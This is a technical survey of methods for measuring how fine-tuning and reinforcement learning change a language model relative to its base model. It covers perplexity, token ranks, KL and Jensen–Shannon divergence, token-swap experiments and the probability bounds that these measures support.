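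They also give an example in which the change of strategy is visible without measuring perplexity. Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing code and others by reasoning in ordinary language. During RLVR, the models used code steadily less until ordinary language dominated. Ordinary language had been more accurate on the training problems, but code had been more accurate on the Minerva benchmark, where performance on problems that suited code then declined. RLVR had shifted the models toward one of two strategies the base model already used.

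This narrowing depends on how the model is trained. Nguyen and colleagues developed a method that trains only on problems where the model's most probable response is wrong and penalizes forgetting the base model's responses. On Minerva, GRPO reduced the pass@256 of the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 66.9% to 60.7%, while their method raised it to 71.7%. Their method also had slightly higher single-attempt accuracy than GRPO. The low perplexities reported for GRPO models may therefore not appear under every form of RLVR.

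### Reasoning traces from other models

Wu and colleagues used perplexity to study problems that a model gained or lost the ability to solve during RLVR. They compared ProRL with its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and grouped problems by which of the two had solved them within the sampling budget. They then measured each model's perplexity on reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had written for those problems. Each table cell gives the perplexity under the starting model, then under ProRL.

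| Problems solved by | Author of the traces | AIME24 | AIME25 | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model only | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.24 → 1.39 | 1.39 → 1.70 | 1.17 → 1.25 |
| Starting model only | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 → 2.12 | 1.54 → 1.98 | 1.51 → 1.83 |
| ProRL only | DeepSeek-R1 | None reported | None reported | 1.41 → 1.28 |
| ProRL only | Claude Sonnet 4 | None reported | None reported | 1.65 → 1.38 |
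| Neither | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.82 → 2.20 | 1.75 → 2.15 | 1.62 → 1.94 |
| Neither | Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.76 → 14.91 | 6.05 → 9.76 | 5.98 → 9.55 |

On the Olympiad problems, DeepSeek-R1's traces had a perplexity under the starting model of 1.17 for problems that only the starting model solved and 1.41 for problems that only ProRL solved. This difference may suggest that RLVR added solutions that had been less accessible, but the scores don't give a cut-off that would work elsewhere. For Claude's traces, the perplexity of 1.65 on problems that only ProRL solved is within the 1.51 to 1.70 range for problems that only the starting model solved. For DeepSeek-R1's traces, the two ranges are only 0.02 apart (1.39 and 1.41).

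The sample is also small. Across all six mathematics benchmarks in Wu and colleagues' main comparison, ProRL solved only five problems that the starting model had missed, and it failed to solve 56 that the starting model had solved. The figures for newly solved Olympiad problems therefore probably describe at most five problems.

Wu and colleagues connect the lower perplexities under ProRL to its new successes, and the higher ones to its losses. The first connection is suggestive, because perplexity fell only on the problems in the table that ProRL newly solved. The second is weaker, because perplexity rose at least as much on problems that neither model solved. ProRL may simply have become less likely to write the way DeepSeek-R1 and Claude do. The table would be easier to interpret if it included problems that both models solved, by far the largest group in mathematics. If perplexity rose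 on those too, a rise would not be a sign of lost ability.

A more basic limit is that neither ProRL nor its starting model wrote the scored traces, so the table doesn't measure how probable ProRL's own solutions were before RLVR. ProRL might have solved the new problems by methods that neither outside model used.

The starting model was also distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the low perplexity it gave DeepSeek-R1's traces partly reflects its training on very similar text. On AIME24 problems that neither model solved, it gave DeepSeek-R1's traces a perplexity of 1.82 and Claude's 8.76.

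The results also show that low perplexity can be weak evidence that a model could solve a problem itself. On Olympiad problems that the starting model failed to solve in thousands of attempts, DeepSeek-R1's traces had a perplexity of only 1.62 under that model. If those traces were correct, the starting model could predict the tokens of a successful solution quite well when given the preceding ones, yet it did not find a solution by itself.

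### New reasoning or new wording

*SAGE* treats high-perplexity outliers as possible signs of new reasoning. *JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses perplexity under the starting model to measure change in linguistic style. A model that solved a problem by a new method could have the same score as one that only adopted a new tone, so a high score alone doesn't show which interpretation is right.

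Duo and colleagues first trained a model to judge whether solutions are correct, then trained it to write solutions with ordinary RLVR. They wanted to know whether learning to judge changes how the model writes. At each step of the judging stage, they sampled ten outputs from their model and ten from a model trained with RLVR throughout, and computed each set's average perplexity under the starting checkpoint, a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B already fine-tuned on worked reasoning.

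It is also an assumption that the result measures style. The model trained to judge writes a critique and a verdict, while the comparison model is trained to solve problems. If the samples came from those two tasks, their perplexities would also reflect the difference in content. The separate count of words such as "but", "wait" and "however" measures style more directly, and Duo and colleagues report that explicit backtracking became less common.

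The paper's accuracy results show that the form of a solution can change a great deal while the number of problems solved barely changes. On MATH-500, ordinary RLVR reached 98.0% with an average of 6,800 tokens per response, while the paper's method reached 97.2% with 2,000. A large difference in perplexity between two such models would therefore not necessarily mean that either had learned new mathematics.

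Style can easily outweigh reasoning in an average over tokens. Suppose a tuned model writes a 1,000-token solution containing 60 connecting words, each with a log-likelihood 3 nats lower than the base model's usual choices. Together they add 180 nats to the solution's negative log-likelihood and raise its perplexity by about 20%. If the solution also contains a new 12-token step, with each token's log-likelihood 5 nats lower than usual, the step adds 60 nats and raises the perplexity by only about 6%. Familiar wording could therefore give a solution with the new step a lower perplexity than an unfamiliarly worded solution without it.

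Results from Wu and colleagues suggest that a writer's style can affect a trace's log-likelihood under the base model. They looked at Olympiad problems that only the starting model or only ProRL solved. On these problems, DeepSeek-R1's traces and Claude's differed by 0.16 to 0.26 nats per token under the starting model. The difference between problems that only the starting model solved and those that only ProRL solved was 0.09 to 0.19 nats per token. Changing who wrote the trace therefore had about as much effect as changing which model could solve the problem, or more. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 may also reason differently, so the difference between their traces may not all be style.

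*SAGE* gives a reason to doubt its own interpretation of outliers. It describes surprisal, the negative log-probability of a token, as mainly reflecting rare wording or unusual numbers, and as a weak guide to where reasoning branches. Averaging surprisal into a perplexity reduces the influence of a single odd word, but not of an unfamiliar style used throughout the response.

The paper also tested surprisal as a guide to exploration. One version of its method adjusted GRPO's KL penalty to favour tokens with high surprisal under the model being trained, and another favoured points where the model's prediction had high entropy. The table averages the results over three mathematics benchmarks.

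| Training | Accuracy on one attempt | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO favouring surprising tokens | 25.2% | 71.8% |
| GRPO favouring high-entropy points | 28.4% | 72.9% |

Favouring surprising tokens lowered single-attempt accuracy and barely changed pass@256, which fits the view that surprisal mostly detects unusual wording. But the differences are small, and results on individual benchmarks often varied by several percentage points between runs, so the comparison is only weak evidence against surprisal.

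*SAGE* also looked for particular strategies in correct solutions to AIME problems. Proof by contradiction appeared in 0.7% of the starting model's solutions, 0.8% after GRPO and 3.3% after the version that favoured high-entropy points. Since the starting model already used it occasionally, training seems to have recovered a rare strategy rather than discovered a new one. The starting model had received light fine-tuning before RLVR, so these percentages don't show whether the strategy came from pretraining.

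Counting strategies tests more directly than perplexity whether reasoning changed, but style can still affect the count. *SAGE* identified proofs by contradiction from keywords, so a model that learned to state its method more explicitly would score higher even if it used the method no more often.

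## Scoring token by token to find where the models part

Scoring each token under both models identifies the unlikely tokens in a response. The experimenter can then read them in context to judge whether they express a new step of reasoning or just an unfamiliar turn of phrase, a difference that perplexity doesn't show.

### What to record at each position

The tuned model writes a response, and both models then score it by teacher forcing. For each token, the experimenter records:

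- the base model's probability for the token
- its rank in the base model's predictions, where 1 is the most probable token
- its log-ratio between the tuned and base models
- a divergence between the two models' full predictions at that position

The divergence takes in the tokens that the tuned model could have written there but didn't. At a single position, KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the tuned model's possible next tokens. It becomes infinite if top-p sampling has removed a token from the base model's predictions but not from the tuned model's. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this problem by comparing each model's prediction with the average of the two:

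M = ½ (P_base + P_tuned)

JS = ½ KL(P_base ‖ M) + ½ KL(P_tuned ‖ M)

It is 0 when the predictions are identical and log 2, or about 0.69, when they have no tokens in common.

Suppose a solution has just reached a total, and the two models give these probabilities for the next word:

| Next word | Base model | Tuned model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.79 |
| "But" | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.10 |
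| "Wait" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.08 |

If the tuned model writes "Wait", the token has a base probability of 0.1, a rank of 3 and a log-ratio of 2.08. The KL divergence at this position is 1.37 nats and the JS divergence is 0.28.

The measures don't always give the same result. If the base model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.4 and the tuned model raises that to 0.99, the token's rank stays at 1 but the log-ratio is 0.91. A large divergence may also mean only that the models give more probability to different synonyms. The experimenter therefore has to sort the positions by log-ratio or divergence and read the highest ones in context. Some will be template markers, or two ways of splitting the same word into tokens. The rest are the tokens of interest, whose effect would be diluted in an average over the whole response.

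Chance can also produce low ranks when the tuned model samples its responses. If the base model gives 10% of its probability to tokens outside its top three, 10% of its own samples at that position will rank fourth or lower. Scoring the base model's reference sample the same way shows how often this happens. Many studies avoid the problem by ranking the tuned model's most probable token at each position instead of a sampled one.

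The results also depend on which model generated the text. Scoring the tuned model's responses shows what the base model would have to do differently to write them. If the responses come from the base model instead, the scores show what the tuned model would change in them, but they don't cover contexts that occur only in the tuned model's responses.

### Chat-tuned models

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) introduced the method of sorting tokens by their base rank. They had chat models answer 1,000 requests by always choosing the most probable token, then looked up each token's rank under the base model. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

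For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal, and the remaining 7.8% were shifted. Lin and colleagues put the shifted share slightly lower, at 5% to 7%, for three pairs of models. One of the three tuned models had learned from human preferences, and the other two only from demonstrations.

The shifted tokens were mostly words that set the tone or organise the answer, such as "However", "Here" and "To", or that begin a refusal, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Tokens that stated facts were mostly unshifted. In one answer about dogs, the base model's top choices included the key word "Chihuahua" and the figures for the breed's size. Lin and colleagues conclude that chat tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant and that the knowledge comes from pretraining.

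They also tested this by having base models write whole answers. Given a system prompt and three examples in an assistant's style, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or surpassed their tuned versions in the paper's evaluation. This is stronger evidence than the ranks, because no tuned model wrote any part of the answers. But the three examples supply the style, so the result shows only that a base model can follow an assistant's style when shown it.

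The difference between the models shrank as the answers went on. Under the base model, the average rank of the chat model's token fell below 5 soon after the fifth token, and by the end the token's probability could be close to 1. The method causes part of this decline, because later predictions are conditioned on a long passage of assistant-style text, which makes more of the same easier to predict.

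### How much of the change is style

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) found in *NUDGING* that most of the shifted positions were ones where the base model was uncertain. The base model gave its top token a probability below 0.5 at over 80% of the shifted positions, but at only 11% of all positions.

Fei and colleagues used this to combine a large base model with a small chat model. The base model writes until its top probability drops below a threshold, then the chat model supplies one word and the base model continues. On 11 benchmarks, the base model, Llama-2-70B, averaged 33.8% alone, and the 7-billion-parameter chat model averaged 42.5%. Together they averaged 57.9%, slightly above the 70-billion-parameter chat model's 56.7%. The small model affected only about a tenth of the tokens.

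The small model can't have supplied much of the knowledge, so this result supports the view that the large base model already had it. But "style" is a misleading word for what changed, because a phrase typical of an assistant's style can also determine whether the answer is correct. In one example, the base model answers an arithmetic question at once and gets it wrong. When the chat model adds "So, let's", the base model works through the steps and gets it right.

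Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured the superficial part of alignment. They froze all of a Llama-2 base model except its output layer, the final step that converts the model's internal state into token scores, and trained that layer to imitate the chat model. This training can change which words the model prefers, but not how it processes the preceding text.

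Changing only the output layer matched the chat model's results on safety and toxicity. It recovered an average of 58% of the gain on grade-school math and 78% on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. It also removed nearly all of the KL divergence from the chat model over roughly the first ten tokens, but less later in the response.

One of their examples shows why the later tokens matter. The modified base model lays out a shopping problem in clear steps, then adds $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model gets the correct total of $694. At the first digit of the total, the base model's top choice is 8 and the chat model's is 6. This digit would be one of 15 entries in a table of shifted tokens, most of them words like "To" and "find". A count of shifted tokens gives them all equal weight, even though this is the one that makes the answer right.

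*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) disputes the idea that the change fades with length in reasoning models. The researchers took solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and measured how often smaller models would have chosen a different token. The disagreement with an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter base model fell to about 20% early in the response, then rose and stayed near 30%. The disagreement between a base model and its instruction-tuned version fell and stayed low.

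Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction-following. However, the models again disagreed mostly on words that direct the argument, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Disagreement was about 40% at the beginnings of sentences and dropped to about 15% within a few tokens. Disagreement stays high over the whole response because a reasoning model keeps stopping to reconsider where the base model would have gone on.

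The comparison also mixes the effects of training and size, since the reasoning model has about 20 times as many parameters as the base model. Size can't be the whole explanation, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on similar reasoning agreed with the large one much more closely from the start. But to measure what training changed, Li and colleagues would have had to score the solutions under the 32-billion-parameter base model that the reasoning model came from.

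### Safety training

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured the per-token KL divergence between the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. The answers came from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards the researchers had removed. For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

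Neither model being compared wrote those answers, and the chat models would almost never have written them. The measurement therefore shows that once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model's predictions soon come to resemble the base model's. It can't show how the base model would score the chat model's refusals.

Qi and colleagues' second measurement is closer to the procedure described above. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, had the resulting model answer harmful requests, and compared its predictions with the original chat model's at each token of those answers. The divergence was again largest at the beginning. Because they started from a chat model, the result shows where harmful fine-tuning changed a safety-trained model, not a pretrained one.

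The pattern depends on how developers do the safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to reason about safety before it answers. The KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts but very low on general prompts. One would expect a sustained divergence if the whole response now includes reasoning that the base model wouldn't have written, but it doesn't show whether that reasoning is sound or merely in a different style.

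### Models trained by reinforcement learning

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) is the most detailed token-level study of RLVR. It compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR versions. One, SimpleRL, was trained with a fairly conservative form of GRPO. The other was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise faster. Each RLVR model wrote 32 solutions to every problem in the 2024 AIME, and the researchers computed the JS divergence from the base model at every token.

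| Measure | DAPO | SimpleRL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on AIME 2024 (base model: 8.2%) | 44.8% | 25.5% |
| Positions with near-zero divergence | Over 83% | Over 98% |
| At divergent positions, tuned model's top token is in the base model's top three | Over 80% | Over 90% |
| At divergent positions, tuned model's top token has a base probability below 0.01 | About 5% | Almost none |

The last two rows cover only positions with a JS divergence above 0.1. Even there, the tuned model's most likely token was also the base model's most likely token about 30% of the time, so training had changed that token's probability but not its rank.

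Meng and colleagues computed these divergences after applying top-p, which could exaggerate the number of unchanged positions. If both models assign the same token a probability above the top-p threshold, truncation leaves only that token in both distributions, so the divergence between them is exactly zero. They report that the pattern held at other top-p settings and with estimates of the untruncated distributions.

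Training the SimpleRL model mostly changed predictions the base model was uncertain about, while training the DAPO model also changed some it was confident about. Divergence was highest near the start of a solution and rose slightly again at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. The same word's divergence also varied by position. For example, "the" was among the most common words at divergent positions, but nearly all of its occurrences had low divergence.

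Meng and colleagues describe RLVR as reordering tokens that were already plausible under the base model, but allow that the rare exceptions may matter. The 5% figure for DAPO could be more important than it looks. If a solution had 200 divergent positions, 5% would be ten tokens, and ten tokens with base probabilities below 0.01 have a combined probability below 10⁻²⁰. The more successful of the two models also had more of these exceptions, although two models are too few to show a connection.

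*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in four smaller pairs of models. At 1% to 4% of positions, the RLVR model preferred a different token that was still in the base model's top five. On average, that token ranked a little below second in the base model. At another 0.01% to 0.12% of positions, the preferred token was outside the top five, although the abstract states that it was always inside. That is at most about one token in an 800-token solution.

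Akgül and colleagues suggest that this explains why Yue and colleagues found low perplexities for RLVR responses. The explanation fits those results, but the two studies scored different text. Akgül's team had the base model write the solutions and checked which tokens the RLVR model would have changed. Once an RLVR model makes one of those changes, it continues from different text, so the count misses its later departures from the base model.

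### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether the divergent tokens cause the gain in accuracy, Meng and colleagues had one model write a solution and let the other choose the token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. The counts below exclude swaps that left the token unchanged.

| Swap (AIME 2024) | Tokens per solution | Share of solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
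| SimpleRL's tokens into the base model's text | 38 | 3.86% | 8.2% | Above 25% |
| Base model's tokens into SimpleRL's text | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | Below 8.3% |
| DAPO's tokens into the base model's text | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | Above 44% |
| Base model's tokens into DAPO's text | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | Below 8.5% |

On AIME 2025, swapping in an average of 13 SimpleRL tokens raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to above 14%, more than the 12.7% SimpleRL reached by itself. Swapping base model tokens into SimpleRL's outputs was just as damaging as on AIME 2024, even though those tokens mostly looked reasonable in context.

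Some of this recovery is guaranteed. If the tuned model chooses the token wherever the two models differ noticeably, the models nearly agree on the remaining tokens, so the mixture has to behave much like the tuned model. Akgül and colleagues ran an extreme version in which both models always chose their most probable token. Replacing the base model's token with the tuned model's at every disagreement then reproduces the tuned model's solution, which guarantees the exact match in accuracy that they report.

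Meng and colleagues also limited the number of swaps, after which the base model had to finish the solution without help. Accuracy rose steadily with the number allowed, and even the first few swaps improved it measurably. Neither this result nor the sparsity of the swaps was guaranteed. The base model can evidently carry out much of a solution once a few of the choices have been made for it.

Zhang and colleagues tested what was special about those choices. Their decoder took the RLVR model's favourite token wherever it differed from the base model's, at about 4% of positions, and sampled from the base model elsewhere. On 120 AIME problems this raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. They then ran variations on the same problems:

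| Who chooses the tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" at fixed cues | 4.5% |
| Base model after "Alright", using its own favourite token at disagreements | 14.7% |
| Base model, using the RLVR model's favourite token at disagreements | 18.4% |
| RLVR model alone | 19.3% |

Forcing the base model to use the reflective words by rule made it worse, so the RLVR model's benefit depends on using them at the right moment and on many less noticeable choices. In solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about 75% of the swapped tokens were ordinary changes of wording and only about 2% were opening or pausing words.

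A few tokens can also change everything written after them. The base model wrote 96% of each mixed solution, yet these solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the RLVR model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. The remaining 4% therefore doesn't measure how much the two models' own solutions differ.

The swaps also use more information than the number of tokens suggests, because the RLVR model had to process the text at every position to determine whether to swap the token. Suppose a solution needs 38 particular choices, each among three plausible tokens. That gives more than 10¹⁸ possible combinations, and training could have added the knowledge of which one works. Many combinations probably work, since the base model solves some problems on its own, but the experiments don't show how many.

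### The contrast with supervised fine-tuning

Fine-tuning doesn't always produce sparse changes. When Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B to imitate worked solutions, many more positions diverged from the base model, and divergence was higher throughout the response. *SRFT* (2025) reports the same contrast for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where changes in token probability clustered near zero after reinforcement learning and were much larger after supervised fine-tuning.

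Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics questions. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, and the other was trained using GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The two copies scored similarly on MATH-500, at 85.0% for imitation and 87.8% for GRPO, up from 60.4% for the base model. But the imitation copy had a much larger KL divergence from the base model and larger changes in token rank. The tokens that shifted in the GRPO copy were mainly logical connectives such as "But" and "So", while the imitation copy shifted many kinds of token, some irrelevant to the task.

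As with perplexity, a larger divergence doesn't mean that a model has learned more mathematics. The imitating copy probably diverged more because imitation pushed it towards another author's habits, whereas GRPO reinforces solutions that the model wrote itself. Training a third copy to imitate the base model's own correct solutions would help separate the effect of who wrote the solutions from the effect of the training method.

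Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in the models' weights. They kept only the largest component of the change that reinforcement learning had made to each weight matrix, and rescaled it to the size of the full change. The resulting models kept about 99% of the trained models' performance on average. Models trained by imitation or distillation needed many more components. The reinforcement learning update therefore has a simple form, but it could still change behaviour a great deal.

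### Plausible tokens after an improbable beginning

Teacher forcing limits all of these token scores. The base model conditions each prediction on the text the tuned model has generated so far, which shifts its predictions. A token can therefore score as likely even if the base model would rarely have produced the preceding text itself.

Suppose a tuned model writes a 2,000-token solution with 50 forks, where it takes a direction that the base model would take only one time in ten. The base model gives every other token a probability of 0.99. The solution's perplexity under the base model is then 1.07, with 97.5% of the tokens almost certain, and no single fork looks unusual. But the probability that the base model would take all 50 forks the same way is 0.1⁵⁰, or 10⁻⁵⁰.

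Multiplying the probabilities is valid even if the forks aren't independent. By the chain rule, the 0.1 at the thirtieth fork is already conditional on the branches the solution took at the previous 29. If the base model had taken a different branch at the third fork, it might never have reached the thirtieth.

The ranks that Lin and colleagues report have the same limitation. A marginal token, which ranks second or third, can't have a probability above one half, and a shifted token, which ranks fourth or lower, can't be above one quarter. A 300-token answer with the average shares they report would have about 43 marginal tokens and 23 shifted ones, so the base model's probability of writing it is at most about 10⁻²⁷, even though 92% of the tokens are in the model's top three.

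Neither figure proves that the base model couldn't give an equally good response, because both are for one exact route, and the base model's own long responses are also too improbable to recur. Comparing the base model with the tuned model is more informative. If the tuned model gives the chosen token at each of the fifty forks a probability of 0.9, it makes all fifty choices about once in 200 attempts, and the log-ratio over the forks is 110 nats. If it gives each choice a probability of 0.1, as the base model does, perhaps because there are ten equally good ways to phrase the step, the log-ratio is zero and fine-tuning hasn't made those choices any more likely.

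Most forks may not affect the outcome either. If only two of the fifty decide whether the solution succeeds, and the base model gives the right choice at each a probability of 0.1, it will make both choices about once in 100 attempts. If five of them matter, it will make all five right choices about once in 100,000 attempts, and 1,000 samples would have about a 1% chance of including a success.

Results from Zhang and colleagues show that the probability of one exact solution can greatly understate a base model's ability to solve a problem. In 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, their decoder made about 240 token swaps per solution that changed the text. None of the inserted tokens was the base model's first choice, so each had a base probability of at most one half, and about 240 of them together had a probability below 10⁻⁷⁰. Yet across all 120 problems,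 the base model solved 61.6% when given 256 attempts, about the same as the RLVR model's 61.4%, so it evidently had other ways to reach many of the answers.

A more direct test is to cut the tuned model's response at several points and have the base model continue from each one. Suppose the base model solves a problem in 2% of attempts from the question alone, 3% after the first 50 tokens of the tuned model's solution and 40% after the first 80. The decisive step is probably between tokens 50 and 80, and the experimenter can read that passage to identify it. The experimenter can then sample the base model from token 50 and count how often it takes the same step in any wording. If it does so in one continuation out of 20, fine-tuning made an occasional step more frequent. If it never does in several thousand, then even if the step's individual tokens looked plausible, the base model rarely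 takes it, even after those 50 tokens.

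## What the scores can and cannot show about inclusion

The likelihood of a tuned model's outputs under the base model does not reliably show whether the base model could already behave as the tuned model does. Researchers have taken high likelihood as a sign that it could, as Yue and colleagues did for reasoning, and low likelihood as a sign that fine-tuning added something new. The first inference can fail because two tuned models can have the same perplexity even though one of them writes almost nothing the base model would write. The second can fail because a behaviour can be common in the base model even though every wording of it is rare.

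### Equal perplexity, different divergence

A response's score under the base model splits into two parts:

−log P_base(y | x) = −log P_tuned(y | x) + log [P_tuned(y | x) / P_base(y | x)]

The two terms on the right, averaged over the tuned model's responses, are that model's entropy and the KL divergence. Base-scored perplexity depends only on their sum.

Suppose two tuned models write 1,000-token responses, and the base model scores both at 0.30 nats per token.

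| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Base-scored perplexity | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Base-scored negative log-likelihood per token | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Model's own entropy per token | 0.20 | 0.299 |
| KL divergence over 1,000 tokens (nats) | 100 | 1 |
| Chance that the base model writes one of the model's usual responses | e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | e⁻¹, or 37% |

The last row assumes that each model's log-ratios are all close to their average. A response with a log-ratio of 100 nats is e¹⁰⁰ times less probable under the base model than under the tuned model. If nearly all of Model A's responses are like this, their combined probability under the base model is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, so the base model would practically never write any of them. Model B's usual responses make up more than a third of what the base model writes.

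If the base model's own responses also average 0.30 nats per token, comparing scores with a reference sample won't distinguish the two models. The average log-ratio does distinguish them, but computing it also requires the tuned model's probabilities. If the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 10 nats, the average over 100 responses has a standard error of 1 nat. That is easily small enough to distinguish an average of 100 nats from 1 nat, but not 1 nat from 2.

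Plotting the individual log-ratios is also useful because the average can mislead. A tuned model might write exactly as the base model does 90% of the time and produce responses with a log-ratio of 1,000 nats the other 10%. Its KL divergence would be about 100 nats, like Model A's, even though most of its responses would be ordinary for the base model.

Base-scored likelihoods alone still give an upper bound on the KL divergence. Entropy can't be negative, so the divergence can't exceed the average total negative log-likelihood. If a tuned model's short refusals average 3.5 nats in total under the base model, the divergence is at most 3.5 nats. For Models A and B the upper bound is 300 nats, which is too high to be useful. A bound of 5 nats for a 1,000-token response would require a perplexity of about 1.005.

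### One behaviour, many wordings

The second inference, from improbable responses to new behaviour, fails because many different texts can show the same behaviour, and the behaviour's probability is the sum of theirs. If a base model can refuse a request in 10,000 ways and gives each a probability of 10⁻⁵, it refuses 10% of the time. An experimenter who scored just one of those refusals would get a probability of 1 in 100,000 and might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had created the behaviour.

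*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for multiple-choice tests. In one example, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the options for what he should use are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model assigns much of its probability to "bathtub", which is correct but not an option. That leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" may score higher. Similarly, when asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A."

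To correct for this, Holtzman and colleagues divided an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is". This measures how much the question raises the answer's probability, so rare wordings are no longer at a disadvantage. With the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions but fell from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, which asks how a passage continues.

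Comparing an output's probability after two different prompts can help interpret its base-model score. If a refusal has a probability of 10⁻⁵ after a harmful request and 10⁻⁸ after a request for a recipe, it is 1,000 times more likely after the harmful request, so the base model already connects that wording with harmful requests. But this ratio doesn't show how often the base model refuses, because it covers only one wording of a refusal.

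*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the missing probability directly. For each listed answer, it subtracts the probability of the answer as written from the combined probability of the answer and all its synonyms. According to the paper, synonyms can't change the model's choice if all unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the top two have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, unlisted strings with a total probability of 0.1 can't change the choice.

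This condition is of little use for free-form responses. If an experimenter scores 50 refusals and their probabilities add up to 0.05%, the other 99.95% belongs to unscored texts, so the base model's refusal rate could be almost anything from 0.05% upwards.

### What a small divergence guarantees

A small KL divergence does support a limited claim of inclusion, and the claim covers behaviours rather than exact texts. Let a be the probability that the tuned model shows a behaviour in response to a given prompt, and b the probability that the base model does. Sorting responses into those that show the behaviour and those that don't discards information about which model wrote them. The divergence between the sorted outcomes therefore can't exceed the divergence between the full responses:

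KL ≥ a log(a / b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a) / (1 − b))

With h(a) = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a), the binary entropy in nats, the right-hand side becomes

−h(a) − a log b − (1 − a) log(1 − b)

The last term, including its minus sign, is never negative, so the inequality still holds without it. Rearranging gives a lower bound on b:

b ≥ exp(−(KL + h(a)) / a)

For a divergence of 5 nats and a behaviour that the tuned model shows 90% of the time, h(a) is 0.325 and the exponent is −5.92, so the base model must show the behaviour at least once in about 370 samples on average.

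| KL divergence | Tuned model always shows the behaviour | 90% of the time | 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 1 in 2.7 | 1 in 4.4 | 1 in 30 |
| 5 nats | 1 in 150 | 1 in 370 | 1 in 88,000 |
| 10 nats | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 96,000 | 1 in 1.9 billion |
| 20 nats | 1 in 490 million | 1 in 6.4 billion | 1 in 9 × 10¹⁷ |

These are minimum rates, and the true rates may be much higher. They don't depend on the log-ratios being close to their average, and they hold for any definition of the behaviour, including one that the experimenter chooses after reading the responses.

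The guarantee is almost useless for behaviours the tuned model rarely shows. At 1 nat, a behaviour that appears in 1% of the tuned model's responses has a guaranteed base rate of about 1 in 10⁴⁶. Fine-tuning could therefore have introduced an occasional harmful act that the base model would in practice never produce, with little effect on the divergence.

The bound also applies to each prompt separately. An average of 5 nats over 100 prompts could mean 5 nats on every prompt, or 500 nats on one and 0 on the other 99.

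### Why a large divergence settles nothing

The bound only says how rare the behaviour could be. For a tuned model that always shows the behaviour, there is an exact identity, which Wu and colleagues derive for correct answers:

KL = −log b + (divergence between the two models' responses among those that show the behaviour)

The first term measures how rare the behaviour is in the base model. The second measures how differently the tuned model carries it out, including its wording, length and method. Suppose the base model refuses 10% of the time, in 10,000 equally likely ways, and the fine-tuned model always refuses.

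| How the tuned model refuses | KL divergence | From the rarity of refusing | From the choice of wording | Base rate guaranteed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all 10,000 wordings equally | 2.3 nats | 2.3 | 0 | 1 in 10 |
| Always uses the same wording | 11.5 nats | 2.3 | 9.2 | 1 in 100,000 |

The base model refuses 10% of the time in both rows. Base-scored perplexity is also the same in both, since every refusal has a probability of 10⁻⁵ under the base model. Only the KL divergence changes, because the second model concentrates its refusals on one phrase.

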